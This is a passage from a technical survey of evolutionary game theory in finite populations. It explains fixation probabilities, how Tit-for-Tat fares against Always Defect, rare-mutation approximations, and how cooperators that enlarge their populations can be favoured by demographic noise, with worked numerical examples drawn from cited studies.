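Halving the tolerated deviation ε at the same level of risk requires a population four times as large. The constant c does not depend on N, but it shrinks with the length of the period, T, in proportion to e^{−2λT}/T, where λ limits how sharply the rate of change can vary with x. The population needed for a given guarantee therefore grows exponentially with T.

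This is a worst-case guarantee, and populations near a stable state follow the equation for much longer. Benaïm and Weibull prove that the expected time a population stays near such a state grows at least exponentially with N.

For a lone TFT player, the bound agrees with the fixation formula. Under the replicator equation, TFT's share starts at 1/N and declines, so to cross the barrier, the actual share would have to deviate from the predicted one by almost 1/17. The chance of this within any fixed time falls exponentially as N grows.

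The bound is much less informative about a lone mutant with an advantage. Under the equation, the mutant's lineage needs a time of order ln N to grow from one individual to a noticeable share of the population, and for large N this is longer than any fixed T. If the lineage dies out early, its share differs from the predicted path by only a few individuals out of N. The bound therefore allows an advantageous mutant to disappear, even in a very large population.

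### Where the two models disagree

Advantageous mutants usually disappear if their advantage is small, whereas under the replicator equation a strategy that does better while rare always spreads. In the finite model with w = 1, if A dominates B, *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives a lone A player a fixation probability of 1 − d/b in the limit of large N. In the earlier example with b = 1.02 and d = 1, that is about 2 per cent. How well A does once it is common does not matter here, because the risk of extinction is concentrated in the first few births and deaths, when nearly all of A's partners are B players.

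For a lone TFT player the two models agree in the limit, since both give it no chance. They differ more visibly for larger starting groups. The equation sends TFT to extinction from a share of 3 per cent and to a complete takeover from 10 per cent. The finite model with w = 0.1 gives these chances of a takeover:

| N | One TFT player | 3% TFT | 10% TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% | 13% | 47% |
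| 1,000 | 0.25% | 15% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.00000006% | 0.3% | 99.99% |

In a population of 100, whether TFT starts above or below the barrier barely predicts whether it succeeds. It succeeds about one time in eight when it starts with three players, which is below the barrier, and fails more often than not when it starts with ten, which is above it. In a population of 10,000, the replicator equation's prediction is nearly always right. TFT's chances do not always move steadily towards that prediction as the population grows. When it starts at 3 per cent, TFT does slightly better in a population of 1,000 than in one of 100, but its chances collapse in still larger populations.

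In the finite model, a successful takeover in a game with two stable states takes on the order of N ln N steps when the population is large, compared with N(N − 1) steps for a neutral mutant. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* tested about 50,000 random payoff tables at each population size from 2 to 100 and found no game of this type in which a takeover was slower than under neutrality. TFT's takeovers are therefore rare in large populations but quick when they happen, because selection has more time to remove a lineage that lingers below the barrier. The replicator equation predicts that a population exactly at the barrier stays there forever, whereas a finite population soon moves to one side or the other.

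In games where each strategy does better when rare, the mixture lasts forever under the replicator equation but only for a very long time in the finite model. When a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, for example, the stable mixture is 60 per cent A. With w = 1, adding ten individuals to a large population multiplies the average time until one strategy disappears by nearly eight. The equation is therefore a good description of anything an observer could see in a population of several hundred, even though one strategy eventually disappears in the finite model.

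Matching the two models can be harder in the other direction. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* examines which Moran process would reproduce a given replicator equation. If the equation has a stable mixture, a two-player game may not be enough. Depending on where the mixture lies, the matching process may need a game with many players.

Benaïm and Weibull call the eventual departure from a long-lasting state metastability. They give two conditions under which a finite population is certain to end up uniform: players can abandon any strategy while others are in use, and nobody can adopt a strategy that has disappeared. Imitation and the Moran process satisfy both. Here too, the result depends on whether population size or time is taken to infinity first. A sufficiently large population stays close to the equation's path over a fixed period,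 but if the population size is fixed instead, everyone eventually plays the same strategy, and only a new mutation can then restart the process.

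## How much cooperation lasts when mutants keep arriving

In the Moran process, a takeover is final only because offspring always copy their parents. If offspring occasionally adopt a different strategy, no takeover is permanent, and the question becomes how much of the time the population cooperates.

### From takeovers to shares of time

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, found a simple way to calculate this share when mutations are so rare that the population is almost always uniform and occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. The probability of a jump from all-B to all-A equals the chance that an A mutant appears times its fixation probability. With K strategies, these jump probabilities form a K × K table, and the long-run shares are those at which jumps into each state balance jumps out of it.

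Fudenberg and Imhof prove that the true shares converge to these values as the mutation rate goes to zero. The time spent in mixtures of two strategies shrinks in proportion to the mutation rate, and the time in mixtures of three or more shrinks faster, so what happens in a three-way mixture doesn't affect the limiting shares.

For two strategies, the method gives the earlier formula with mutation rates added. If μ_A is the chance that a B player's offspring plays A, and μ_B the chance of the opposite mutation, the share of time spent as all-A is

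μ_A ρ_A / (μ_A ρ_A + μ_B ρ_B).

In the ten-round game with N = 10 and w = 0.1, a TFT mutant has a 15.2 per cent chance of taking over an AllD population, and an AllD mutant has a 1.9 per cent chance of taking over a TFT population. If each mutation happens once in a million births, a period of defection lasts 6.6 million births on average and a period of cooperation lasts 52 million. The population therefore cooperates 89 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for a population of 20.

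Unequal mutation rates can change this considerably. If TFT players produce AllD offspring ten times as often as AllD players produce TFT offspring, cooperation falls to 44 per cent of the time in the population of ten, but only to 93 per cent in the population of 20. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) show in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* that payoffs generally outweigh any fixed mutation bias once the population is large enough.

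They also show that the risk-dominant strategy can lose in the long run, even if everyone earns more when all play it. Suppose that hunters earn 5 when they meet each other and 1.2 when they meet someone who plays safe, while a safe player always earns 3. Hunting is risk-dominant because 5 + 1.2 exceeds 3 + 3. But in a large population with w = 1, the long-run winner is the strategy with the higher average logarithm of fitness over all mixtures, which is 1.06 for hunters and 1.10 for safe players. Reproduction in the Moran process depends on fitness ratios, so a fall from 3 to 1.2 has a larger effect than a rise from 3 to 5. As N grows, the share of time the population spends hunting goes to zero.

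A high long-run share of cooperation may also take far too long to reach. With N births per generation, TFT takes over an AllD population at a rate of μ × Nρ per generation, compared with μ for a neutral mutant. TFT therefore replaces an AllD population of 250 at 4.6 times the rate expected from drift, but replaces one of 10,000 about 180,000 times more slowly than drift would. The two-strategy formula still predicts that the larger population cooperates practically all of the time, because AllD takes many orders of magnitude longer to replace TFT, but a population that starts with 10,000 defectors will in practice show only defection.

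The method works only if mutations are rare enough, and how rare depends on the game. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) measures the method's error and treats coexistence games separately. These games are harder to approximate because the method requires that no new mutant arrive while a stable mixture of strategies lasts, which can be a very long time.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

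Adding a third strategy, always cooperate (AllC), to AllD and TFT changes the result. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found that a finite population with mutation cycles from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD. The population can spend almost all of its time at TFT. Models of infinite populations lead one to expect defection instead, because AllD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that scores higher against itself than any other strategy scores against it.

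The running example shows how the cycle arises. AllC and TFT both cooperate in every round when they meet, so they earn 30 points each. An AllC mutant in a TFT population is therefore neutral and takes over with probability 1/N. Once AllC has replaced TFT, nobody retaliates against defectors. AllD earns 50 points against AllC, while AllC earns nothing. In a population of 100 with w = 0.1, a single AllD mutant has a 35 per cent chance of taking over.

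Applying Fudenberg and Imhof's method to the three strategies, with all mutations equally likely and w = 0.1, gives these shares of time:

| N | AllD, if AllC never appears | AllD, with all three | TFT, with all three | AllC, with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 49% | 37% | 13% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 54% | 11% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 29% | 71% | 0.2% |
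| 5,000 | almost 0 | 99% | 1% | almost 0 |

The population never spends much time at AllC, but defection returns because of it. In populations of 100 or more, AllD almost never replaces TFT directly. A period of TFT ends when AllC drifts to fixation, and each AllC mutant has probability 1/N of fixing. A period of AllD ends when TFT takes over, and each TFT mutant has probability ρ of fixing. The ratio of time at TFT to time at AllD is therefore close to Nρ.

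The long-run outcome here therefore depends on the neutral test, whereas with only two strategies it depends on the reverse test. Cooperation is most common at around N = 250, where Nρ peaks and AllD's share is about 17.5 per cent. Above about N = 1,730, Nρ falls below 1 and the population spends most of its time defecting. The time average is concentrated on TFT only when Nρ is very large.

*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity* (Imhof and Nowak, 2010) extends the analysis to all reactive strategies, which cooperate with one probability after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Mutants arrive one at a time and may differ greatly from the residents. Imhof and Nowak removed particular strategies and compared the long-run results. They concluded that TFT is only a weak catalyst for the emergence of cooperation, while AllC is a strong catalyst for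 the emergence of defection. TFT matters more in the three-strategy example because without it the only cooperators left are AllC players. Among all reactive strategies, others that resemble TFT can probably have much of the same effect.

Mistakes weaken TFT's position further. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) gives a TFT mutant a 1.3 per cent chance of replacing AllD in a population of 100, slightly above the 1 per cent chance of a neutral mutant. But AllC players avoid the runs of retaliation that mistakes set off between TFT players, so an AllC mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over a TFT population. TFT's periods therefore end sooner than in the table.

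The rare-mutation method also assumes that TFT always arrives in a uniform population. Wang, Fu and colleagues calculated what happens if it arrives in a mixture of AllC and AllD, with N = 50 and w = 0.1, in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*. In a donation game over m rounds, selection favours a TFT takeover in at least some mixtures if the cost-to-benefit ratio is below about (m − 1)/(m + 2), and in every mixture if the ratio is below about (m − 1)/(m + 2.6). With ten rounds the two limits are 0.75 and 0.71, so the starting mixture has only a modest effect on whether selection favours TFT.

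### Entering without a penalty

TFT's difficulty in large populations comes from losing the first round to AllD. If the game lasts so long that one round hardly affects the average, TFT and AllD both earn 1 point per round when they meet, while two TFT players earn 3 each. A lone TFT player then behaves almost exactly like a defector and is not penalized for being rare. The number of TFT players drifts as a neutral mutant's would until they meet one another often enough for their cooperation to matter.

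With these payoffs, selection outweighs drift once TFT has roughly √(N/w) members. For w = 0.1 and N = 10,000, that is about 316 players, or 3 per cent of the population. TFT's chance of taking over is then about 0.36 per cent, or 36 times the neutral benchmark. This multiple, Nρ, grows as √N because the barrier is at zero. In the three-strategy cycle, the population therefore spends less of its time in AllD as N grows, from about a fifth at N = 100 to 8 per cent at 1,000 and 3 per cent at 10,000. Large populations have the opposite effect when the ten-round game includes a one-point penalty.

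An exact tie is easily broken, because maintaining a memory may lower a strategy's payoff. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) studies repeated games in which more complex strategies carry a small payoff penalty. AllD is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy, yet populations can still leave full defection through a series of almost neutral mutants. How close a mutant is to neutral depends on N. If the penalty for TFT is 0.01 points per round in the example above, the barrier reduces ρ by a factor of about e for every 400,000 individuals, so the penalty hardly matters in a population of 10,000.

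Cooperators can also enter a population of defectors without a disadvantage if they recognise one another. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* models individuals with visible tags, where cooperators help only those who share their tag. A cooperator with a new tag has nobody to help, so it does as well as the defectors around it. If its lineage spreads by chance, its members begin to help one another. Defectors with the same tag can later exploit them, and the population then returns to defection until cooperators with another new tag appear.

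These escapes are harder in a very large population, where types take so long to go extinct that a few defectors with every tag remain. Any new group of cooperators therefore shares its tag with defectors. Frequent mutation between all types has the same effect, although simulations still produced cooperation at high mutation rates if the benefit was large enough relative to the cost.

Agents can also recognize each other by their decision procedure. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Two such agents can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if each knows that the other uses the same procedure, and they can still defect against everyone else. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) put these agents into evolutionary competition with agents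 that follow rival decision theories.

The penalty returns when recognition is imperfect. Suppose recognisers play a donation game with B = 3 and C = 1, fail to recognise one another a fifth of the time, and mistake defectors for recognisers equally often. Two recognisers then earn an average of 1.6 each when they meet, while a recogniser who meets a defector earns −0.2 on average and the defector earns 0.6. The barrier is therefore one sixth of the population, the share above which recognisers earn more than defectors. If recognisers start as 10 per cent of a population of 10,000, they are below the barrier, and with w = 0.1 and no mutation they have less than a 1 per cent chance of taking over.

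If 0.2 per cent of offspring switch strategy, in either direction, more switch to recognition than away from it, because defectors outnumber recognisers. When recognisers make up 10 per cent of the population, this adds about 0.16 percentage points to their share per generation, while selection removes only 0.08. Their share passes the barrier and reaches about 90 per cent within some 200 generations. The same happens in an infinite population, so mutation overturns the defecting majority here without the population being small. With a mutation rate below about 0.1 per cent, recognisers would remain a minority for a very long time.

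### When larger populations cooperate more

As population size grows, cooperation first rises and then falls in the three-strategy cycle, but mostly rises in other models. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which is the best reply to itself. The first earns 1 point against its own kind, the second 2.5 and the third 4, but when the first meets the third, the first earns 2 and the third 0.1. In a population of ten, the first strategy prevails 72 per cent of the time and the third 22 per cent. In a population of 50, the first prevails 8 per cent of the time and the third 92 per cent. Harming rivals is an advantage in a small population, but in a larger one a strategy's payoff against itself matters more.

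The same effect appears in repeated games between extortionate and generous strategies. An extortionate strategy ensures that its user gets the larger share of any gain above mutual defection. A generous strategy ensures that its user bears the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin found in 2013 that, in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies can replace uncooperative ones of this family and resist being replaced.

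A small calculation makes the reason visible. In the donation game with B = 3 and C = 1, let the extortioner take twice its partner's gain and the generous player accept twice its partner's shortfall. When the two meet, the extortioner earns 4/3 per round and the generous player 2/3. Two extortioners earn nothing, however, and two generous players earn 2 each. The generous player's average lead over the extortioner in a population of N is

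(2N/3 − 2)/(N − 1),

whatever the mixture. The extortioner leads in a population of two, the strategies tie in a population of three, and the generous strategy leads in every larger one.

Larger populations also help cooperation in Nowak's 2026 simulations of repeated games, where mutants are not rare. With 100 players and one mutation per 10,000 updates, many Prisoner's Dilemmas stayed at low payoffs. Raising the mutation rate to one per 100 updates increased payoffs, and with 1,000 players at that rate, every Prisoner's Dilemma he tested reached the maximum payoff. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation was common in donation games even when its cost was 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

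To find out why, Nowak measured how long populations remained in cooperative and defecting states. Up to a point, more mutation shortened periods of defection at every population size he tested, because it supplied more of the TFT-like players that can invade together. Its effect on periods of cooperation depended on population size. These periods usually end when reciprocators drift towards being too lenient. In populations of 500 or 1,000, mutation slows this drift by maintaining a diverse community of cooperators, but in a population of 100, more mutation shortened cooperative periods.

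Frequent mutation therefore removes much of the disadvantage that a large population has in the TFT example, where a single lineage must reach the barrier on its own. At a mutation rate of one in a hundred, about ten mutants arise per generation in a population of 1,000, compared with one in a population of 100. Part of the apparent effect of population size thus comes from the larger supply of mutants.

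Mutation can also help cooperation in smaller populations. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak found high levels of cooperation at intermediate mutation rates, even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost. Their simulations of players who remember one round used populations of 100. At low mutation rates, cooperation among such players requires a benefit of more than twice the cost.

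These results also depend on which mutants arise. Nowak's mutation rule often produces strategies that nearly always or nearly never cooperate after a given outcome. Cooperation was much less common when the probabilities of cooperating were drawn uniformly instead. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* also reports less cooperation under plausible mutation patterns in which some mutations are more likely than others than when all are equally likely.

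A larger population can help cooperation when individuals move around. Inaba and Akiyama (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability*, simulated agents who search a grid for rich areas, play with their neighbours and copy the most successful neighbour if they are short of resources. Cooperation became more common as the number of agents rose from 500 to 16,000, but doubling the number to 32,000 made almost no difference. Inaba and Akiyama attribute the rise to more frequent encounters between cooperators.

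The grid stayed at 80,000 cells, so the share of occupied cells rose from 0.6 to 20 per cent as the population grew. The simulation therefore shows the effect of density at least as much as that of population size, and a larger population spread over a proportionately larger area might not cooperate more. Population size also changed how the environment affected cooperation. Among agents who seldom moved, cooperation did better in a stable environment when there were fewer than about 2,000 of them, and better in a changing one when there were more.

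Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that if every defector always earns more than every cooperator and mutation favours neither action, the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half at any population size. The result holds for the Moran process and the Fermi process. The proof compares each process with a version in which all payoffs are equal. Cooperation and defection are interchangeable in that version, so each averages one half. Because defectors earn more in the actual game, its payoffs can only lower the share of cooperators from there.

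The limit applies even when cooperating would raise a player's own payoff. In a public goods game that includes the whole population, contributing does so when the multiplier r is larger than N, but defectors still earn more than contributors, and others copy them. If players instead compare their current payoff with what they would earn by switching, cooperation rises above one half as soon as r exceeds N. Foster and colleagues checked the limit by simulation in populations of up to 100. The limit does not apply to TFT, which earns more than AllD once it is common enough.

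A similar trade-off appears when individuals learn from their own experience instead of copying others. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, in a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. The batch size, which is the number of interactions sampled before each update, corresponds to the population size N because random variation in the updates shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. Learners with smaller batches escaped defection sooner. However, small batches also make cooperation easier to lose, because the rates of switching in both directions fall exponentially with batch size.

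## When cooperators make the population larger

The result that selection never favours unconditional cooperators in a well-mixed population assumes that a habitat holds the same number of individuals whatever they do, but cooperators often change that number. For example, yeast cells that release a sugar-digesting enzyme also feed their neighbours, and can reach higher numbers than cells that release none. A lone cooperator among defectors then has fewer individuals to replace than a lone defector among cooperators.

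### Small populations are easier to take over

Suppose first that cooperating carries no fitness penalty, so both types reproduce equally well in any mixture. A lone newcomer's chance of taking over is then the neutral benchmark, which is one divided by the size of the population it enters, even if that population later grows or shrinks. If a habitat holds N_y individuals when all are defectors and N_x when all are cooperators, a lone cooperator among defectors takes over with probability 1/N_y, and a lone defector among cooperators with probability 1/N_x. With N_y = 90 and N_x = 100, these chances are 1.11 and 1 per cent.

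Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, added a cost. In their model, cooperators open up new places in the habitat and defectors cause places to disappear, so the population size moves between N_y and N_x. Each death is slightly more likely to strike a cooperator than the cooperators' share of the population would suggest, and s measures this disadvantage. In an infinite population the cooperators always die out. In a finite one, if s is small, the chances of a takeover are roughly

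1/N_y − s/2 for a lone cooperator and 1/N_x + s/2 for a lone defector,

so the cooperator has the better chance if

s < 1/N_y − 1/N_x.

With 90 defectors or 100 cooperators, s has to be below 0.11 per cent. With 900 or 1,000, it has to be below 0.011 per cent. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade also solved the model's equations numerically for populations of up to 150. The results agreed very closely with a refined version of this condition, which gives practically the same limit here.

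Cooperators who meet the condition pass the reverse test but not the neutral test. At s = 0.05 per cent, the cooperator's chance is 1.086 per cent, below its neutral benchmark of 1.111 per cent, while the defector's chance is 1.025 per cent, above its benchmark of 1 per cent. Selection still works against the cooperator and for the defector, but the cooperator has the higher chance only because it has fewer individuals to replace.

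### The cost that producers can bear

Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, derived the population sizes from births, deaths and crowding instead of assuming them. Producers in their model release units of a public good, such as an enzyme, that speeds up everyone's reproduction equally. Using a unit does not destroy it, but units decay over time. The model has these quantities:

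| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | A defector's birth rate without the public good (not the payoff b of earlier sections) |
| ε | Cost of producing: a producer's birth rate without the good is b(1 − ε) |
| p | Rate at which one producer releases units of the good |
| δ | Rate at which each unit decays |
| r | Effect of the good: each unit present adds r/R² to everyone's birth rate |
| κ | Effect of crowding: each individual present adds κ/R² to everyone's death rate |
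| R² | Size of the habitat, as an area or a volume |

A population of defectors stops growing when its birth rate b equals its death rate κN/R², which gives N_y = bR²/κ. A population of N producers keeps about pN/δ units of the good in circulation. If producing costs nothing, births and deaths balance at N_x = bR²δ/(δκ − pr). This requires δκ > pr, since otherwise the population would grow without limit.

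The total population settles quickly, while its composition changes slowly. Random births and deaths move the population away from the size the habitat can hold at its current mixture, and it then grows or shrinks back with the ratio of the two types unchanged. Suppose a habitat can hold 100 defectors, 200 producers, or a mixture such as 50 defectors and 100 producers. If chance adds ten defectors to that mixture, crowding shrinks the population to about 55 defectors and 91 producers. If chance removes ten defectors instead, the population grows to about 44 defectors and 111 producers. The number of producers averages 101 over the two cases, one more than before. Fluctuations in the number of producers have the opposite effect, but it is only half as strong in this habitat.

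On balance, then, fluctuations raise the expected number of producers. Constable and colleagues express this as

dx/dt = bx(1 − x/K_x)[F(x)/R² − ε] + noise,

where x is the number of producers per unit of habitat and K_x is the value of x when everyone is a producer and producing is free. F(x) is the push from random fluctuations. It is positive if producers make the population larger, but dividing it by R² makes it fade as the habitat grows. The cost ε does not fade.

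The push changes the number of producers but not their average share. In the example, that share is two thirds both before and after the fluctuations, because mixtures with a higher share of producers are also larger. If producing carries no disadvantage, a type's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share, which again gives 1/N_y and 1/N_x.

With a cost, a lone producer is more likely to replace the defectors than a lone defector is to replace the producers if

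ε < (κ/(bR²)) ln[δκ/(δκ − pr)].

This looks less forbidding in terms of the two population sizes. The factor κ/(bR²) is 1/N_y, and the fraction inside the logarithm is N_x/N_y at zero cost, so the condition is

ε < ln(N_x/N_y)/N_y.

Doubling the habitat doubles both populations without changing their ratio, so it halves the highest tolerable cost. In a habitat that can support either 90 defectors or 100 producers, that limit is 0.117 per cent, close to Houchmandzadeh and Vallade's figure.

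The first row below uses the population sizes that Constable and colleagues chose to represent yeast:

| Relative habitat size | Defectors alone | Producers alone | Highest tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 302 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 280 | 3,020 | 0.85% |
| 100 | 2,800 | 30,200 | 0.085% |

They took the 6 per cent cost of making the enzyme from an experiment. In the smallest habitat, their formula gives a lone producer a 1.4 per cent chance of taking over and a lone defector a 0.7 per cent chance. Without the cost, the chances would be 3.6 and 0.3 per cent. So here too a producer is more likely to take over than a defector, even though selection lowers the producer's chance and raises the defector's. In a habitat ten times as large, the defector is nearly two million times more likely to take over than the producer.

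The yeast figures are only illustrative, because the population of 28 was not measured and depends on values of κ and R chosen to demonstrate the effect. The model also applies the cost only to the baseline birth rate b. In a population of producers, more than nine births in ten come from the enzyme's benefit, so a 6 per cent cut in b reduces a producer's total birth rate by only about 0.6 per cent. If the measured cost applies to all of a yeast cell's reproduction, the model considerably understates the cost.

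The derivation assumes a large habitat and a small cost, but the effect is strongest in small habitats. Constable and colleagues simulated the original births and deaths and averaged the results of 2,000 runs, which matched the predicted trade-off well. To their surprise, their formula for takeovers remained accurate up to costs of about 1/R². The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the approximation.

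The result also requires the mutant to enter a population that has already settled at its usual size. If a habitat starts with equal numbers of both types, producers have no advantage even when producing has no cost, and any cost makes them less likely than defectors to take over. Frequent disturbances that reduce both types and let them regrow would therefore favour defectors. Constable and colleagues compare this with r–K selection, an older ecological theory in which frequent disturbance favours fast reproduction and stable, crowded conditions favour traits that support a dense population.

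The same calculation implies a limit on how much enzyme producers evolve to make. Yeast that makes slightly more enzyme reaches 499 cells in the smallest habitat instead of 302. In competition with ordinary producers, this increase can offset an additional cost of at most ln(499/302)/28, or 1.8 per cent of b. If costs rise faster than output, an intermediate level of production can outcompete both higher production and no production.

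### Many small patches

A tolerable cost of several per cent requires populations of a few dozen, which seems to rule out microbes that live in their millions. But a large population may consist of many small patches that exchange few migrants. Suppose that migration is so rare that each migrant's lineage dies out or takes over its new patch before the next migrant arrives. Producer patches send out migrants in proportion to N_x, and each migrant takes over a defector patch with probability φ_x. Defector patches send them out in proportion to N_y, each with probability φ_y of success. Producer patches therefore spread if

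N_x φ_x > N_y φ_y.

Under this condition, larger numbers help producers in two ways, because a larger patch is harder to invade and also sends out more invaders. This doubles the tolerable cost to 2 ln(N_x/N_y)/N_y, or 17 per cent for the yeast values.

In a patchy population, total size no longer matters much. At a cost of 6 per cent, producer patches convert defector patches about 22 times as readily as the reverse. Once a lone producer's descendants hold one patch, they have about a 96 per cent chance of taking over all the others, whether there are dozens of patches or thousands. The lone producer's overall chance of taking over therefore stays near 1.4 per cent. A neutral mutant among 280,000 defectors in 10,000 patches would have a 0.0004 per cent chance, so producers pass both the neutral test and the reverse test. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade had found the same amplification for a row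 of colonies, where a lone defector's chance of taking over tends to zero as the number of colonies grows.

Very fast migration and diffusion of the public good turn the patches into a single large population. With 16 patches, the tolerable cost for yeast would then fall from 17 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Constable and colleagues simulated 16 patches with different rates of migration and diffusion. With very little migration and a public good that stayed in its patch, the results matched the theory. At the rates they estimated for yeast, producers could still be more likely to win. Raising either rate a hundredfold weakened the producers' advantage, which disappears if either rate is high enough.

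Producers can withstand more migration the further the cost lies below the limit. In a simulation of 10,000 patches, each of which could hold 28 defectors or about 129 producers, the producers increased at a cost of 2 per cent even though migration was about a hundred times the estimated rate, so that an individual in a patch of defectors moved about five times as often as it reproduced. The producers gained because patches with more producers held more individuals. Unlike cooperators on networks, they did not depend on living apart from defectors, since nearly every patch contained both types for most of the run.

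### Larger populations also produce more mutants

Comparing 1/N_y with 1/N_x assumes a single mutant on each side. McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, object that a larger population also produces more mutants. If every individual mutates at rate μ, a population of N_x producers generates defectors at rate μN_x, and each defector takes over with probability 1/N_x. Takeovers by defectors therefore happen at rate μ, as do takeovers by producers. Cost-free cooperation then has no long-run advantage, and costly cooperation has a disadvantage.

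In Constable and colleagues' model, the source of newcomers therefore decides the outcome. The table gives the rate of takeovers by producers divided by the rate of takeovers by defectors:

| Source of newcomers | Ratio of takeovers | Yeast values, 6% cost | Highest tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation, in proportion to population size | e^(−εN_y) | 0.19 | None |
| One newcomer of each type | (N_x/N_y) e^(−εN_y) | 2 | 8.5% |
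| Migration between patches, in proportion to patch size | (N_x/N_y)² e^(−εN_y) | 22 | 17% |

A single isolated population that depends on its own mutants belongs in the first row, where yeast producers would occupy the habitat only about 16 per cent of the time. The reversal in one well-mixed population is therefore the weaker of Constable and colleagues' two results. The objection weakens the result for patches much less, because newcomers there are mostly migrants. McLeod and Day agree that a trait can spread between groups by increasing the number of individuals that leave.

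McLeod and Day also ask when random fluctuations can favour cooperators in a population that mutation keeps mixed. The answer depends on turnover, an individual's birth rate plus its death rate. Turnover divided by population size determines how strongly the two types' shares fluctuate. A population spends more time at shares where these fluctuations are weak, because it moves away from them more slowly. In Constable and colleagues' model, turnover rises in proportion to population size, so the ratio of the two is the same for every mixture and fluctuations favour neither type.

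McLeod and Day broke this tie with a small change to the model, adding the same constant to everyone's birth and death rates, which leaves all growth rates unchanged. In their example, a population of cooperators is six times as large as one of defectors but has only twice the turnover, so shares fluctuate less when cooperators are common. In simulations with a small cost of cooperation, cooperators then prevailed if the habitat was small enough, whereas they never did in the original version. The advantage disappears if mutations are very rare, because the population is then almost always uniform and only the rates at which each type takes over from the other matter. Fluctuations always favor costless help that lowers death rates, but they may favor or hinder costless help that raises birth rates.

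### When success makes offspring numbers erratic

Fluctuations can favour cooperators even when both types reach the same population size. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies the donation game in a population whose births and deaths happen independently. Payoffs raise an individual's expected number of offspring, as usual, but also the variance of that number. Let v be the added variance for each additional expected offspring, and let M be the population size at which births and deaths balance. Under weak selection, M is practically the same for cooperators and defectors.

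Defectors have higher payoffs, so their numbers fluctuate more. Suppose a habitat that supports 100 individuals has 50 of each type. If chance adds 20 defectors, the cooperators' share falls to 41.7 per cent, and if chance removes 20, it rises to 62.5 per cent. Crowding or regrowth then restores the total without changing the share, which averages 52.1 per cent over the two cases. Fluctuations in the number of cooperators lower their average share, but these fluctuations are smaller. Unlike in the public-good model, the net effect acts directly on the cooperators' share.

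If cooperators start with share p₀, their chance of taking over is approximately

ρ ≈ p₀ + [wC/((v₀ + 1)B₀)](v − M)p₀(1 − p₀),

where B₀ is the birth rate without the game and v₀ is the variance per offspring at that baseline. The sign depends only on v − M. If v is larger than M, selection favours cooperators replacing defectors and opposes the reverse, so cooperators pass both tests. A higher cost then helps them, because it widens the gap between the payoffs.

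The condition is very demanding. In a population of a million, v would have to exceed a million, but in standard models, where births follow a Poisson process, v is 1. Wang and colleagues constructed examples that reach such values by making births rarer but litters larger as payoff rises. They suggest that their model may suit ocean species in which a few parents produce most of the young, or behaviours that spread by imitation when a few individuals have very many imitators. Those cases make a large variance plausible, but the model needs the variance to rise steeply with payoff.

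The effect is also small under the weak selection that the formula assumes. In one setting, with M = 100, v = 140 and equal numbers at the start, the formula predicts that the cooperators' chance rises from 50 to 50.07 per cent. The results of 50 million simulations per setting agreed with the formula. The condition on v is easier to meet in a population that starts small and grows slowly, because v only has to exceed the initial population size.

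A large v reverses the effect of every payoff difference, so the strategy that earns less becomes more common in any game, whether or not it is cooperative. For TFT against AllD, the invasion barrier would become a stable mixture of the two strategies. In the ten-round game, TFT would spread from a single player but stop at about 6 per cent of the population.

### Populations that can die out

Cooperators may also be the only survivors because a population of defectors cannot sustain itself. McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2017), in *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size*, modelled a population with separate generations, in which everyone shares one public good and each individual has a random number of offspring. Defectors have more offspring on average than cooperators in every mixture of the two types. In one example, however, a population of only defectors slowly shrinks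 towards extinction, while a population of only cooperators grows to around 900.

In about 15 per cent of the runs that started with five cooperators and five defectors, the defectors died out by chance, and the cooperators were still thriving after a billion generations. In the other runs, the whole population soon died out. Cooperators were at a disadvantage as long as defectors were present, so selection had not reversed. But anyone who looked at the surviving populations later would find only cooperators and might conclude that selection had favoured them.

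With mutation, the number of cooperators and their share of the population can move in opposite directions. If selection turns a population of 100 with 50 cooperators into one of 300 with 120, there are more cooperators but their share has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. McAvoy and colleagues found this pattern in their model, where a stronger effect of the public good on reproduction can make the population larger while defectors increase their share. This cannot happen in a population of fixed size, where the number and the share always rise or fall together. Mutation can even keep alive a population that would otherwise die out, by steadily supplying cooperators.

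### Payoffs that fluctuate for everyone

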